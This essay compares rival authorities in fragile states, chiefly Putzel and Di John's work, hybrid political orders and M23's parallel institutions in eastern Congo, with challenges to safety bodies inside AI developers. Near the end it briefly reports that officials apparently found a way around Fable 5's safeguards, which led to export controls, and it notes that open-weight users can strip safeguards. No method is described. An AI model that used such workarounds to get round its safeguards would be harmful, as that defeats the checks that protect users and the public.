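# Rival authorities in fragile states and in the safety governance of AI developers

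## What do fragile-state analysts mean by rival institutions?

A fragile state is a country whose government is in serious danger of losing control through war, collapse or the gradual loss of territory. Aid agencies and scholars took up the term in the years after 2001, mostly for poor countries that had been through a civil war or seemed close to one. They still disagree about what makes such a state weak. Some researchers attribute much of this weakness to competition between rules. On their account, a state is fragile when people can follow the rules of someone else, such as a chief or militia commander, and do so when those rules conflict with the law. The idea grew out of research on countries such as Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Something similar may happen in companies that build advanced AI. These companies have set up bodies to decide whether a model is safe,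 and employees, investors or business partners may be able to override or avoid them.

In this literature, an institution is a set of rules that people expect one another to follow, together with the bodies that apply them. A country's land law, with its registry and courts, is an institution. So is a village custom about who may farm which field, with the elders who settle disputes over it. Only the land law is a statutory institution, meaning one that the state created and backs. Authority is the power to decide, and it has two parts that different people can hold: formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over the outcome. An authority has legitimacy when the people who live under it believe it has the right to decide. A shopkeeper who pays a levy only because armed men are at the door obeys them without regarding them as legitimate.

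### The 2006 definition

*Crisis, Fragile and Failed States* includes rival institutions in its definition of a fragile state. This single page of working definitions came out of a March 2006 workshop in London and was written for the Crisis States Research Centre at the London School of Economics. It defines a state as fragile when it is significantly susceptible to crisis in one or more of its subsystems, such as the economy, public health or the constitutional order. Sometimes the state's own institutions keep it fragile. For example, property rights may entrench extreme inequality, or a ruling coalition may shut out a region or an ethnic group.

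Under the definition, other rule systems can challenge a fragile state's statutory institutions. The researchers named four sources of such systems: traditional authorities, communities under stress that see little of the state, warlords, and other non-state power brokers. These sources differ in how they gain authority. A village that organises its own night patrol because no police ever come has filled a gap, while a warlord who taxes a road has usually taken something. The researchers presumably grouped them because either can become a rival authority, a group whose rules people follow instead of the official ones when the two conflict.

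The same page separates fragility from crisis and failure, and pairs each condition with an opposite.

| Condition | Meaning | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Crisis is likely in at least one subsystem, and rival rule systems can challenge the state's own | Stable |
| In crisis | The state is under acute stress now, and its institutions may be unable to manage conflict and shocks | Resilient |
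| Failed | The state has collapsed: it no longer performs basic security and development functions or controls its territory and borders | Enduring |

A state in crisis can recover, stay in crisis for years, or collapse, and some local offices may keep working even after a collapse. The researchers refused to call a state failed merely because it performed badly.

### Four dimensions of fragility

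In *Meeting the Challenges of Crisis States*, Putzel and Di John (2012) brought this vocabulary closer to a set of measurements. They drew on the group's comparison of eight core countries to place states on a spectrum from fragility to resilience, which had by then replaced stability as the opposite of fragility. They also described four dimensions along which a state can move.

Putzel and Di John started with force. At the resilient end, the state has a monopoly on legitimate violence, meaning that no other armed group can match its army and police, and that those forces do not prey on citizens. Signs of trouble include a broken chain of command, soldiers without a living wage and the spread of vigilante groups. They treated this dimension as the base for the others, since a government that cannot defeat armed challengers will struggle to collect taxes, hold territory or enforce its law.

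Fragile-state analysts cared about how much tax a state collects, but perhaps more about whether anyone else is collecting it. Smugglers in Zambia cost the treasury money, but there was no evidence that they had ties to organisations seeking to challenge the state. In Congo and Afghanistan, such organisations controlled the smuggling, and violence followed. States also differed in how much they collected. Afghanistan's tax revenue averaged 4.7 per cent of national income in 2003–05, while Rwanda raised its own from 9 per cent in 1994 to over 14 per cent in 2008.

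Territorial reach concerns a country's main settlements, economic sites and contested borders. A government can leave land alone while it is empty and nobody wants it. The growth of the coca trade made parts of Colombia valuable, and guerrillas and paramilitaries could then sustain themselves for decades where the state was absent.

The last dimension runs from institutional multiplicity to institutional hegemony. In institutional multiplicity, several rule systems coexist in one territory and compete for legitimacy. A state has institutional hegemony when its rules prevail wherever they conflict with the others. The state need not abolish the other systems; Tanzania, for instance, took village guard groups into its own security system. Putzel and Di John conceded that this dimension is harder to measure than the rest, and it has no single measure comparable to the tax take.

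Scholars have not used "multiplicity" consistently. Di John (2008), in *Conceptualising the Causes and Consequences of Failed States*, stressed the position of the individual, who faces incompatible rules but can also switch strategically between them. *Institutional Multiplicity* (2010), from the French reference site Irénées, applies the term more neutrally to any case where bodies other than the state provide services, security or dispute settlement, and notes that this need not involve conflict with the state. A church clinic is therefore an example of multiplicity under the Irénées definition, but not under the narrower one used by Putzel and Di John, which includes competition between institutions. The narrower definition is the one relevant to fragility.

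Aid agencies defined fragility differently. In 2007 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted a state as fragile when it lacked the political will or the capacity to provide the functions needed for security, human rights, development and poverty reduction. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which paid for the London research, asked whether a government "cannot or will not" deliver core functions to its people. Putzel and Di John objected that nearly every very poor country lacks the capacity to reduce poverty, so these tests group peaceful poor states with states at war. Tanzania and Zambia ranked 151st and 164th of 182 countries on the UN's human development index in 2007, yet both had avoided civil war. Putzel and Di John also thought "will" too subjective, since observers tend to infer a lack of will after the event from a government's failure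 to act.

The point about poverty seems right, but their own scheme has a similar weakness. They understood fragile states as countries especially vulnerable to large-scale violence, then listed armed groups outside the state's control among the signs of fragility, which comes close to using violence to predict violence. Rival taxes and rival rules are more informative signs, because a country could in principle have plenty of both and stay at peace.

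The OECD has since adopted a different definition. *States of Fragility 2025* (OECD, 2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience in a state, system or community to manage or absorb it. This definition is broad and does not single out rival rule systems. Using it, the OECD found some fragility in all 177 places it analysed, and rated fragility as high or extreme in 61 of them, home to 2.1 billion people.

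### How a rival rule system weakens a state: eastern Congo

Putzel and Di John's two extreme cases of institutional multiplicity were Afghanistan and Congo. The Taliban took Afghanistan's capital in 2021 and became the government. In 2012, Putzel and Di John criticised foreign donors for relying on a UN force to protect Congolese civilians instead of helping to build a disciplined national army. The March 23 Movement (M23), an armed group with Rwandan backing, launched its first rebellion in Congo that year.

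M23 returned in late 2021. *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* (2026), by ACLED, which records political violence, traces what followed. In December 2023 M23 formed a coalition with other armed groups and politicians, the Congo River Alliance (AFC). In early 2025 it captured Goma, a city of more than a million people, and then Bukavu. That December it took Uvira but withdrew to the outskirts under American pressure, so government forces regained the city in January 2026. In October 2026 the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation (FRN) replaced the alliance, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo's ex-president Kabila heads new political-military alliance involving M23* (2026). Its head, Joseph Kabila, was Congo's president from 2001 to 2019, and a military court sentenced him to death in absentia in 2025.

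In the territory that M23 holds, one can watch a rival rule system do its work more or less in stages.

A rival institution gives people another place to take disputes. Suppose two families claim the same plot and the state court rules for one of them. If a second court exists, with armed men to carry out its orders, the losing family can try again there. The first ruling then settles nothing, and people have less reason to seek one. According to AFP's *In DR Congo, M23 militia takes root as diplomacy stalls*, from October 2025, Goma and Bukavu had gone for months without police or courts. The M23 movement set out to fill the gap. Africanews' *AFC/M23 rebellion sets up a parallel justice system in North Kivu* (2025) reported that it inducted 378 magistrates that November, which the Congolese government called illegal. An official of the movement defended the induction by arguing that, under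 the constitution, nobody may be deprived of access to justice. According to Alwihda Info's *RDC : Le gouvernement dénonce une tentative de partition institutionnelle à Goma* (2026), the government considers every judicial and administrative act in the occupied areas void, so if a Goma resident wins a case there, M23 may enforce the judgment but the government won't recognize it.

A rival institution also competes with the state for people's money and loyalty. M23 charges fees to residents, businesses, transporters and aid groups, and draws revenue from coltan, a mineral used in electronics. According to allAfrica's *How Rwanda's M23 Rebels Are Building a War Economy in DR Congo* (2026), this income pays for both its administration and its military operations. Aid groups told allAfrica they feared paying a sanctioned armed group, angering the government if they did, and having to pay twice.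 Afrique XXI's *DRC*, an account of the first year of occupation, reports that rebel leaders promise jobs in the new administration to civilians who show loyalty. ACLED found that deserters from the national army had swollen M23's ranks.

The government also has rivals among its own allies. The army depends on local militias, known together as the Wazalendo, to hold back M23. These militias run roadside checkpoints for income and have fought soldiers sent to dismantle them. ACLED suggests that this reliance is partly deliberate, since many small allies are less able to overthrow the government than one strong force would be. If so, some of the rival authorities in eastern Congo exist because the state's own leaders accepted weaker control in exchange for personal safety.

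Finally, a rival rule system comes with a competing narrative about who has the right to rule and why. M23 calls the places it holds "liberated areas", according to a Global Press Journal story about a building boom in one town, which residents attributed to lower fees. In an interview that allAfrica published as *We're Doing What Tshisekedi Couldn't Do in 8 Years* (Félix Tshisekedi is Congo's president), the governor M23 appointed in North Kivu claimed to have scrapped about 300 of more than 500 taxes. An "ordinance" dated 24 November 2026 provided for a "presidency" and a "Council of the Revolution" in Goma. The government responded in a communiqué on the evening of 29 November, covered in Radio Okapi's *Le gouvernement dénonce un projet d’installation d’institutions parallèles dans les territoires occupés* (2026). The government said that sovereignty belongs to the Congolese people alone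 and that the new bodies disguise a Rwandan war of aggression as a domestic quarrel. Such contests are easier to start than they used to be. Kaplan (2025), in *Piecemeal Transitions in an Age of State Disintegration*, points out that phones and social media have ended weak governments' near-monopoly on mass communication.

It is hard to tell how far Goma's residents accept M23's rule. The best evidence is a Congolese-German study with 98 interviewees, which the University of Bayreuth's *New study sheds light on a de facto state in eastern Congo* (2026) summarises. The vast majority reported far fewer robberies, murders and kidnappings than before the takeover. Witnesses had told AFP, however, that crime had risen sharply. Both accounts may be accurate, but for different months. Some interviewees saw M23 as an alternative to a weak state, others as an occupying force. But they were all living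 under its police and intelligence service, and the study records arbitrary arrests and political intimidation. Under those conditions, both praise for the authorities and silence about them are weak evidence of legitimacy.

M23 and Rwandan troops captured Goma before the new administration introduced its magistrates, taxes and ordinances, so rival institutions do not explain how the state lost the city. They probably do make the loss harder to reverse, because everyone who holds a permit, a judgment or a job from the new administration could lose it if the government returns.

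### The question for AI developers

Here, a developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and decides whether and how to release them. Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given level of risk. A formal safety institution is any body or written procedure that a developer has charged with judging or limiting the risks of its models, such as a safety framework or a review board with the power to delay a release. Formally, these institutions have the role in a developer that statutory institutions have in a state. The question is whether employees, investors, contractors or business partners act as rival authorities to them. An engineer who disagrees with a safety decision can appeal to colleagues or to the press. An investor can make further funding depend on a launch date, and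 a partner may claim that its contract entitles it to a model regardless of what the review board decides. Such disagreement and pressure are normal in any firm, and they amount to rivalry only if people follow the competing claim when it conflicts with the formal decision.

Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Communities of these users have their own views on which safeguards are worth keeping, and the developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. In this respect, the developer fairly closely resembles a state that cannot enforce its law throughout its territory. The comparison is weaker inside the company, where nobody commands an army and management can dismiss people who defy it, so the idea will need some adapting. Eastern Congo also suggests the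 possibility that those at the top tolerate or even encourage rivals because a strong safety institution would constrain them too.

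## Do rival institutions always make governance worse?

Eastern Congo is close to a worst case, because the rival there has an army and a foreign backer. Most people who compete with a state for authority are less alarming. They include village chiefs, elders who settle quarrels and neighbours who patrol at night. Researchers disagree about whether these people hold a weak state back or do work that would otherwise go undone. Likewise, finding a group that can defy an AI developer's safety board would not by itself show that safety suffers.

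### Putting the state's rules first

Putzel and Di John think lasting peace is unlikely where a state cannot make its own rules prevail. They worry that a rebel who can appeal to a second rule system, such as a king's authority or religious law, has a claim to legitimacy as well as guns. The conflict then becomes harder to settle, because the right to rule is much harder to divide than revenue. They would keep chiefs and religious courts but rank the state's law above them.

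Putzel and Di John's main evidence is a comparison of three countries. In Uganda, Yoweri Museveni won a guerrilla war in the mid-1980s with the support of the Baganda, the people of the old kingdom of Buganda, and of other communities that earlier governments had shut out. His government restored the kingdom and gave it legal rights over cultural affairs. The bargain did not hold, and in 2009 supporters of the Kabaka, Buganda's king, rioted in the capital, Kampala. Baganda leaders later challenged the constitution and called for a federal one. Putzel and Di John blame Museveni for his personal style of rule and his slowness to build lasting institutions, and his government for passing over some groups for state posts and army promotions.

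Tanzania's government faced a smaller challenge and handled it better. Villagers discouraged by the absence of police set up their own security groups, the sungusungu, based on local tradition. The government recognised the groups and placed them under its own security system. In Zambia, the ruling party took in the politicians most likely to appeal to traditional authority. Putzel and Di John also cite Durban, South Africa, where leaders brought traditional authorities into city government organisations after apartheid. Those leaders had promised to end violence, and they built a broad coalition around developing the city. Rival authorities come into contact more often in cities than in villages, but Putzel and Di John think cities also offer the best chances of a negotiated settlement.

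These cases support the argument less firmly than they seem to. Uganda's government also gave its rival a limited legal role, so formal incorporation cannot be what set Tanzania apart. Tanzania and Zambia both had national parties that could absorb rival factions, armies recruited from across the country, and poverty spread fairly evenly across regions, any of which could explain the peace. The rivals' aims also differed, since the sungusungu wanted to stop crime while Buganda's leaders wanted a different constitution.

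### Hybrid political orders

Boege, Brown and colleagues (2008) argued in *On Hybrid Political Orders and Emerging States* that it can be "far too short-sighted" to see so-called fragile states as an obstacle to peace and development, or to try to rebuild them on the model of rich Western states. They proposed the term "hybrid political order" for an arrangement in which state and customary or community authorities govern together, with neither fully in charge. They urged analysts to find out "what truly constitutes political order" in these places (quoted in The Broker's *Building peace, states and hybrids*). The title of Boege, Brown and Clements (2009), *Hybrid Political Orders, Not Fragile States*, summarizes their position.

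As the research service GSDRC summarises it, they advised donors to stop treating the state as a product that outsiders can deliver, and to work with communities and customary institutions as well as central government. Visualising Peace's *On Hybrid Politics Orders and Emerging States*, a summary from the University of St Andrews, describes the resulting government as limited in scale. It would leave the functions that depend most on legitimacy to people close to the groups they represent.

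Two related ideas describe looser arrangements. Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist known for his work on Somalia, used "governance without government" to describe how communities without a working state provide their own security and other basic functions, according to a 2013 conference article in The Broker, a Dutch publication on development. He used "mediated state" for a government that reaches such communities by dealing with whoever already runs them. According to Irénées, a mediated state differs from a hybrid order because it has no joint institutions, only bargaining between the government and strong local authorities.

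Christian Lund's "twilight institutions" are bodies that exercise public authority but are not clearly part of the state. A chief's court might be one, if people treat its rulings as binding. *Citizen Attitudes Toward Traditional and State Authorities* (van der Windt, Humphreys and colleagues, 2018) quotes Lund's description of government and chieftaincy institutions that "negotiate, forge alliance and compete" over public authority.

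Supporters of these ideas can point to cases where cooperation got something done. A companion article in The Broker describes how Afghanistan's health ministry asked both tribal and Taliban leaders to authorise a vaccination campaign and rally people to it. The article also defends "forum shopping", or taking a problem to whichever authority seems most likely to help. This can produce confusion and abuse, but it gives people somewhere to go when the official courts fail or become corrupt.

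That article overstates the London researchers' position when it describes them as wanting formal institutions to displace all others. Both camps accept that chiefs and governments can share work, but they disagree about what should happen when the rules conflict. Putzel and Di John want it settled in advance that the state's rules prevail, while in a hybrid order the parties keep renegotiating whose rules apply.

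### Vagueness and despotism

According to The Broker, critics of hybridity warned against replacing the idea of the fragile state with "something even less coherent". They have a point, because almost every country mixes official and unofficial authority to some degree, and calling a country "hybrid" is not very informative until someone specifies who decides what.

Mahmood Mamdani made a harsher objection in 1996, before the term came into use, calling the rule of African chiefs "decentralized despotism". *The Roots of Resilience* (Logan, 2011) sets out his argument that colonial governments turned chiefs into their agents in the countryside, answerable to officials and no longer to villagers. Governments after independence mostly kept the arrangement. If Mamdani is right, praise for hybrid orders may excuse petty dictatorship. Research on Sierra Leone by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, cited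 in *Traditional authority and state legitimacy* (2023), suggests that colonial indirect rule also weakened the state. It left traditional rulers able to resist the growth of a state bureaucracy, and the country failed to develop a strong national identity.

Logan replies that Mamdani cannot explain why chiefs survived. Before 1990 many African governments tried to sideline or abolish them, and an institution that depended entirely on state backing should have disappeared. Pierre Englebert, whom Logan cites, argues instead that governments struggled because they could not draw people's loyalty away from chiefs. Michael Williams found that South African communities valued the chieftaincy for its meaning as well as its daily work, though he thought chiefs also had to deliver results to keep their position.

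Putzel and Di John reply to Mamdani that European monarchies have long existed alongside stable parliaments. This reply seems weak because Mamdani was worried about people who allocate farmland and judge disputes between neighbours, which modern European kings do not do.

Lungisile Ntsebeza's related criticism is harder to dismiss. He argued that rural South Africans cooperated with chiefs because chiefs controlled land and it was not practical to use another authority. Even if a chief has deep historical roots, as Englebert and Williams believe, villagers could still be cooperating because they depend on the chief for land.

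### What the surveys found

Logan used data from Afrobarometer, a survey network that interviewed more than 26,000 people in 19 African countries in 2008–09. Fifty-eight per cent wanted traditional leaders to have more influence over local government, and only 8 per cent wanted them to have less. Support was lower among the most educated, but a majority of them still wanted traditional leaders to have more influence. Sixty-one per cent trusted traditional leaders, against 51 per cent for local councillors, and people who trusted one tended to trust the other.

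Later surveys produced similar results. In the 2019/2021 round, which covered 22 countries, Afrobarometer found that 49 per cent of respondents thought chiefs strengthened democracy and 12 per cent thought they weakened it. In 17 countries surveyed since 2008/09, trust in chiefs held steady while trust in elected leaders fell considerably (Afrobarometer 2022). The African reported exceptions in Morocco, Tanzania and South Africa, where views of chiefs were markedly more negative.

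These figures count against the claim that Africans merely put up with chiefs. They are weaker evidence of whether chiefs govern well, partly because a villager who depends on a chief for land has reasons to speak well of him. Logan also cautions that the 2008–09 surveys mostly covered the continent's more open societies.

Only 20 per cent of Tanzanians said that traditional leaders had significant influence in their community, which fits Putzel and Di John's picture of a state that has subordinated its rivals. But the figure was 71 per cent in Botswana, one of Africa's most stable countries. In Zambia, people saw chiefs as far more important than local government in resolving disputes. So a country can have influential chiefs and still be peaceful. Putzel and Di John could accept this if the chiefs give way when their rules conflict with the law, but the surveys did not cover that.

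The link between trust in chiefs and trust in councillors also doesn't show that one supports the other. Van der Windt and colleagues illustrate the problem with boots and shoes, which are substitutes because a person who buys one has less need of the other. Yet rich people own more of both, so a survey would find that boot owners also tend to own shoes. To learn whether chiefs and the state are substitutes, a researcher has to measure how support for one responds when people's opinion of the other changes.

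They tried to do this with a survey of 3,881 households in 816 villages in eastern Congo, carried out between December 2010 and January 2012. The simple correlation pointed to rivalry. People who wanted a larger role for the chief in development projects scored about 6 percentage points lower on an index of ties to the state. The researchers then fitted a model borrowed from consumer economics. If C is how highly a person values the chief and G how highly they value the government, expected support for the chief is

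C^σ / (C^(σ−1) + G^(σ−1))

and the formula for the government swaps the letters. The number σ (sigma) measures substitution. When it is above 1, a rise in the government's value takes support away from the chief. When it is below 1, the chief gains too, and the two are complements. To estimate σ the researchers needed events that would shift people's opinions from outside, and they used unusual rainfall and changes in local armed conflict.

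The estimate was about 0.2, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the model points to complements. In the simulations, moving from a small rainfall shock to a large one lowered people's opinion of the government, which in turn cut support for the chief from 0.52 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The range for this change just includes zero (a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.01). The researchers found no effect of opinion of the chief on support for the government, although their summary describes the result as running in that direction. They called the analysis exploratory and reported that many similar models failed to produce a stable answer. The evidence is suggestive at best, but it shows how misleading the raw correlation could be.

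### Chiefs inside and outside the constitution

To reconcile the conflicting findings, Henn (2022) proposes in *Complements or Substitutes?* that chiefs complement the state where the constitution gives them an official role and substitute for it where it does not. To test this, Henn mapped the boundaries and headquarters of about 5,700 provinces and districts in 28 African countries. Two neighbouring villages can lie on opposite sides of a district boundary, one close to its district's headquarters and the other far from its own. Farmers and traders cross the boundary freely but officials mostly do not, so the villages should differ in little besides how much contact they have with the state.

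Henn compared places within five kilometres of such boundaries, using 1,032 locations for opinions of chiefs and 3,563 for living standards. Where the constitution recognised chiefs, people on the more remote side thought less of them. An increase in remoteness of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) lowered chiefs' ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations. Where the constitution did not recognise chiefs, people on the more remote side thought more of them.

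Living standards, measured by literacy, wealth and access to water, were generally worse on the more remote side, but the drop was almost three times as large in countries that recognised chiefs.

In Henn's explanation, a recognised chief usually draws a salary and project funds from the state. When the state has little to give, the chief has little too, and villagers hold him partly responsible. An unrecognised chief relies on villagers for labour and contributions and gets the credit if a school or well is built, so he has a reason to step in where officials are absent.

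The evidence is stronger for unrecognised chiefs than for recognised ones. The evidence that recognised chiefs are complements is no longer statistically significant when Henn includes villages more than ten kilometres from a boundary. Most countries that recognise chiefs are in southern Africa, and without that region the difference between countries that recognise chiefs and those that don't has the same direction but is also not statistically significant. The survey measured people's opinions of their chiefs, which are indirect evidence of what the chiefs did. Henn does not claim that recognition leaves people better or worse off overall.

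Even so, the finding complicates both positions. Putzel and Di John treat incorporation as a gain for the state, but it may remove a backup that remote villages need. Supporters of hybrid orders have to consider that joining two authorities can make them fail together.

### Is the argument circular?

Putzel and Di John call the coexistence of rival authorities a "defining characteristic" of state fragility, then describe the all-or-nothing conflict that goes with it as a "pernicious source" of fragility. These claims do not fit together well, because a feature that partly defines fragility does not cause it. If having rival institutions is part of what "fragile" means, then every state with them is to that extent fragile, and no evidence could show otherwise.

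One can repair the argument by removing multiplicity from the outcome and keeping only large-scale violence. This would make the claim falsifiable, because a researcher could measure rival rule systems at one date and check whether they predict later violence.

The researcher would have to identify rivalry before knowing the result, though, and the case studies do not do this. In 2008 an observer could have listed both Buganda and the sungusungu as traditional bodies with a recognised and limited role. Buganda stood out as a rival largely because of the riots the following year. Henn's method avoids this problem, because anyone can read a constitution without knowing how the country fared. But Henn studied opinions and living standards, so the claim about violence has not been tested this way.

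Weak government may also be a cause of rival authorities rather than a result of them. Tanzanian villagers formed the sungusungu because the police were absent, and Putzel and Di John observe that people turn to other protectors when the state cannot keep them safe. A weak state would then have many rival authorities even if those authorities did no harm. The most extreme cases, Afghanistan and Congo, do not settle the question, because they did badly on force, taxation and territory as well as on rival rules, and it is hard to tell which of these did the damage.

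Rival rules can probably prolong a conflict, as in Goma, but whether they usually start one is an open question.

### When plural authority helped and when it harmed

The cases suggest that sharing authority works better when the parties agree on who makes the final decision. Tanzania's village guards did a specific job within a government-run system. In Uganda, the parties disagreed about how power should be divided, and a grant of cultural rights could not resolve that.

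What the local authority stood to gain also mattered. In the vaccination campaign, the Afghan health ministry relied on the standing of local leaders for a task that benefited everyone. But The Broker also describes Afghan nomadic leaders who used their seats in parliament to press for land for their tribes and then took it for themselves. Afrobarometer's respondents made a similar distinction between tasks. While 56 per cent wanted chiefs to have a larger role in governing their communities, 69 per cent thought chiefs should stay out of politics and let people make their own voting decisions.

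The better arrangement depends on the strength of the state. Recognised chiefs seem to add to a government's work where it has money and staff to contribute, but where it has neither, Henn's results favour chiefs who are independent of it and depend on the villagers. A government that is strong in some areas and weak in others has a difficult choice, because a constitution usually sets one rule for the whole country.

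Plural authority was more dangerous when people could not refuse it. The villagers Ntsebeza described could not easily refuse the chief because he controlled the land they needed. Weapons make refusal even harder, and those who hold them can use a local authority for their own ends. Henn, Marchais and colleagues traced how an armed group first ruled through a chief, who collected taxes for it and persuaded people to accept it. As his efforts made the group more legitimate, it began to collect more taxes directly and took over his role in administering justice.

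## What changes when the idea is applied to a firm?

Chiefs and militias are rivals to a government, so finding their counterparts in a company requires deciding what corresponds to the government. It could be the whole company under its management or the safety body inside the company. The choice can determine whether a person counts as a rebel or a loyalist.

### The company or the safety body?

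Suppose a developer's review board votes to delay a model by a month because of a worrying test result. The chief executive orders the launch anyway, and forty engineers refuse to carry it out.

If the company is treated as the state, the chief executive is the government and the engineers are the rivals, because they have substituted their own judgement for an instruction from the person entitled to give it. The review board is then something like a ministry, and a president who overrules a ministry may be governing badly but is not rebelling. If the safety body is treated as the state, the chief executive resembles a warlord and the engineers are law-abiding citizens. Some people are rivals in either case, such as a contractor who bypasses both management and the board by giving the model to a customer without asking anyone.

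Treating the company as the state means its leaders can never be rivals to its safety rules, which settles by definition one of the main disagreements about AI developers. Treating the safety body as the state may overstate its independence, because the executives or directors who want to overrule it may also have created it, picked its members and written its procedures. A chief executive who openly amends a safety framework under a power the framework grants is not defying it, just as a parliament does not defy a law by repealing it.

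The second choice fits better here because the subject is safety decisions, but it needs a limit. An executive is a rival to a safety body only when he or she acts against a rule in force without the right to waive or change it. An executive who has that right may damage safety just as much, but then the fault lies in how the company wrote its rules.

### Courts, contracts and exit

Unlike a state, a company gets its authority from laws it did not make. Company law lets directors run the business, and employment contracts let managers direct the staff. If an engineer leaves with secret files, the company can ask a court to order the files returned. But a dismissed employee or a business partner can also take the company to court, and the judge may rule against it.

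Disputes inside a firm therefore usually have a common judge, which the two sides in eastern Congo lack. A developer and its partner may fight over access to a model, but both will probably accept a court's ruling, so their dispute is less likely to produce two lasting sets of rules. However, a lawsuit can take years while releasing a model takes an afternoon, so whoever controls the model in the meantime may get their way regardless of who was right.

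People also join a company by contract and can leave it. Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, built a theory of authority on this fact in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He thought that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. That person must understand the order, be able to carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Barnard called the range of orders that someone will follow without question their "zone of indifference". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes a similar, later definition by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a worker accepts the boss's choices only within an "area of acceptance".

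Barnard held that employees accept an order only if they believe it fits the organization's purpose, which could cause conflict in an AI developer whose employees understand that purpose differently. A company that recruits people by promising to put safety first has made safety part of its purpose, so an order to skip a test may fall outside their zone of indifference. Employees who joined to get useful products to the public quickly may instead resist an order to wait.

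Taken literally, the theory rules out rival authorities. If an order that people reject never had any authority, nobody can override it. Distinguishing formal from real authority avoids this problem, because the review board's decision remains the formal one even if the whole company ignores it.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how people who are unhappy with an organisation either leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Hirschman suspected that the competition had made the railway worse. The customers most likely to demand better service had moved to the roads, and the railway could survive without them because public money covered its losses.

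When a safety researcher who objects to a launch leaves for a competitor, the developer may likewise lose the person most likely to object to the next one. But the possibility of exit also makes managers listen, especially when many employees threaten to leave together. Employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made such a threat in 2023 after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

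The largest difference from a fragile state is probably that employees can leave more easily. The villagers Ntsebeza describes depended on their chief for land, and few citizens can threaten to move to another country within days. A team of engineers with offers from competitors can threaten to leave almost that quickly. Resigning can still cost them money, since they may have to give up shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. Those shares can also give them a reason to oppose any decision that lowers the company's value.

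### Force and investors' votes

A company doesn't need a monopoly on violence, because the state already has one. The police would soon confront employees who took over a data centre, and a manager can cut off a person's access to the company's systems in minutes.

A rival inside a firm therefore needs other leverage, usually control of something the company cannot easily replace. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI start-ups are unusually dependent on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies. It uses the term "superstakeholder" for an employee, supplier or partner with a large stake in the company's future profits. A company's strongest penalty is dismissal, which does little to deter someone whose departure would delay a model by a year.

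Investors are harder to compare with warlords, because the formal rules grant them many of their powers. In the typical American corporation, shareholders elect the board that oversees the company. Aghion and Tirole add that shareholders also have formal authority over a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and charter changes. If shareholders replace directors who favour caution with others who want to launch sooner, safety may suffer, but the change is closer to an election than to an insurgency.

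An investor who makes further funding conditional on a launch that the board has postponed goes beyond those rights and starts to look like a rival. But if the investor negotiated a right of consent over release dates, an investor who uses it is exercising formal authority, even if the company was unwise to grant it.

### A government above the firm

Unlike a state, a company has a superior that can cancel its decisions under ordinary law. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was reminded of this in June 2026, just after it released Fable 5, a limited version of a more capable model, Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company had tightly restricted access to Mythos 5 because of fears about cybersecurity.

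On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was ordered to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check who its users were.

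The directive overturned a safety judgement that Anthropic had already made. In the weeks before the launch, the company had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. It concluded that the remaining risks were comparable to those of models already in use. The directive gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It considered the method narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without such a workaround.

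Officials, however, reportedly thought Amazon's findings were enough to raise national security concerns, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

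Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately. Lawfare explains that such a letter lets the department avoid the public notice and comment that slow ordinary rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as one of the letter's two legal grounds. That act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

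The government's powers here are not fully settled. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is whether a company has "exported" anything when its model answers a prompt from someone abroad. Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system.

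An armed group that made a government reverse itself within hours would be a very powerful rival. The Commerce Department was not a rival to Anthropic in this sense, because American law can rank the department's orders above a company's decisions, and Anthropic accepted that ranking. The company objected to this order and to the lack of a fair and transparent process, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

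A developer is more like one of Henn's recognised chiefs than like a state, because it runs its own affairs within limits that a government can redraw. People who lose an argument inside the company can therefore take their evidence to the government. If officials act on it, the losing side gets its way without winning over or threatening colleagues.

### Is anyone in a firm really in charge?

The comparison so far has assumed that a company has a government of some kind, an assumption that James March questioned in *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* (1962). He described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors, suppliers and others who want different things, whereas economists usually described it as a single decision-maker pursuing only profit. Executives act as political brokers among these groups, and the firm's goals result from the bargaining.

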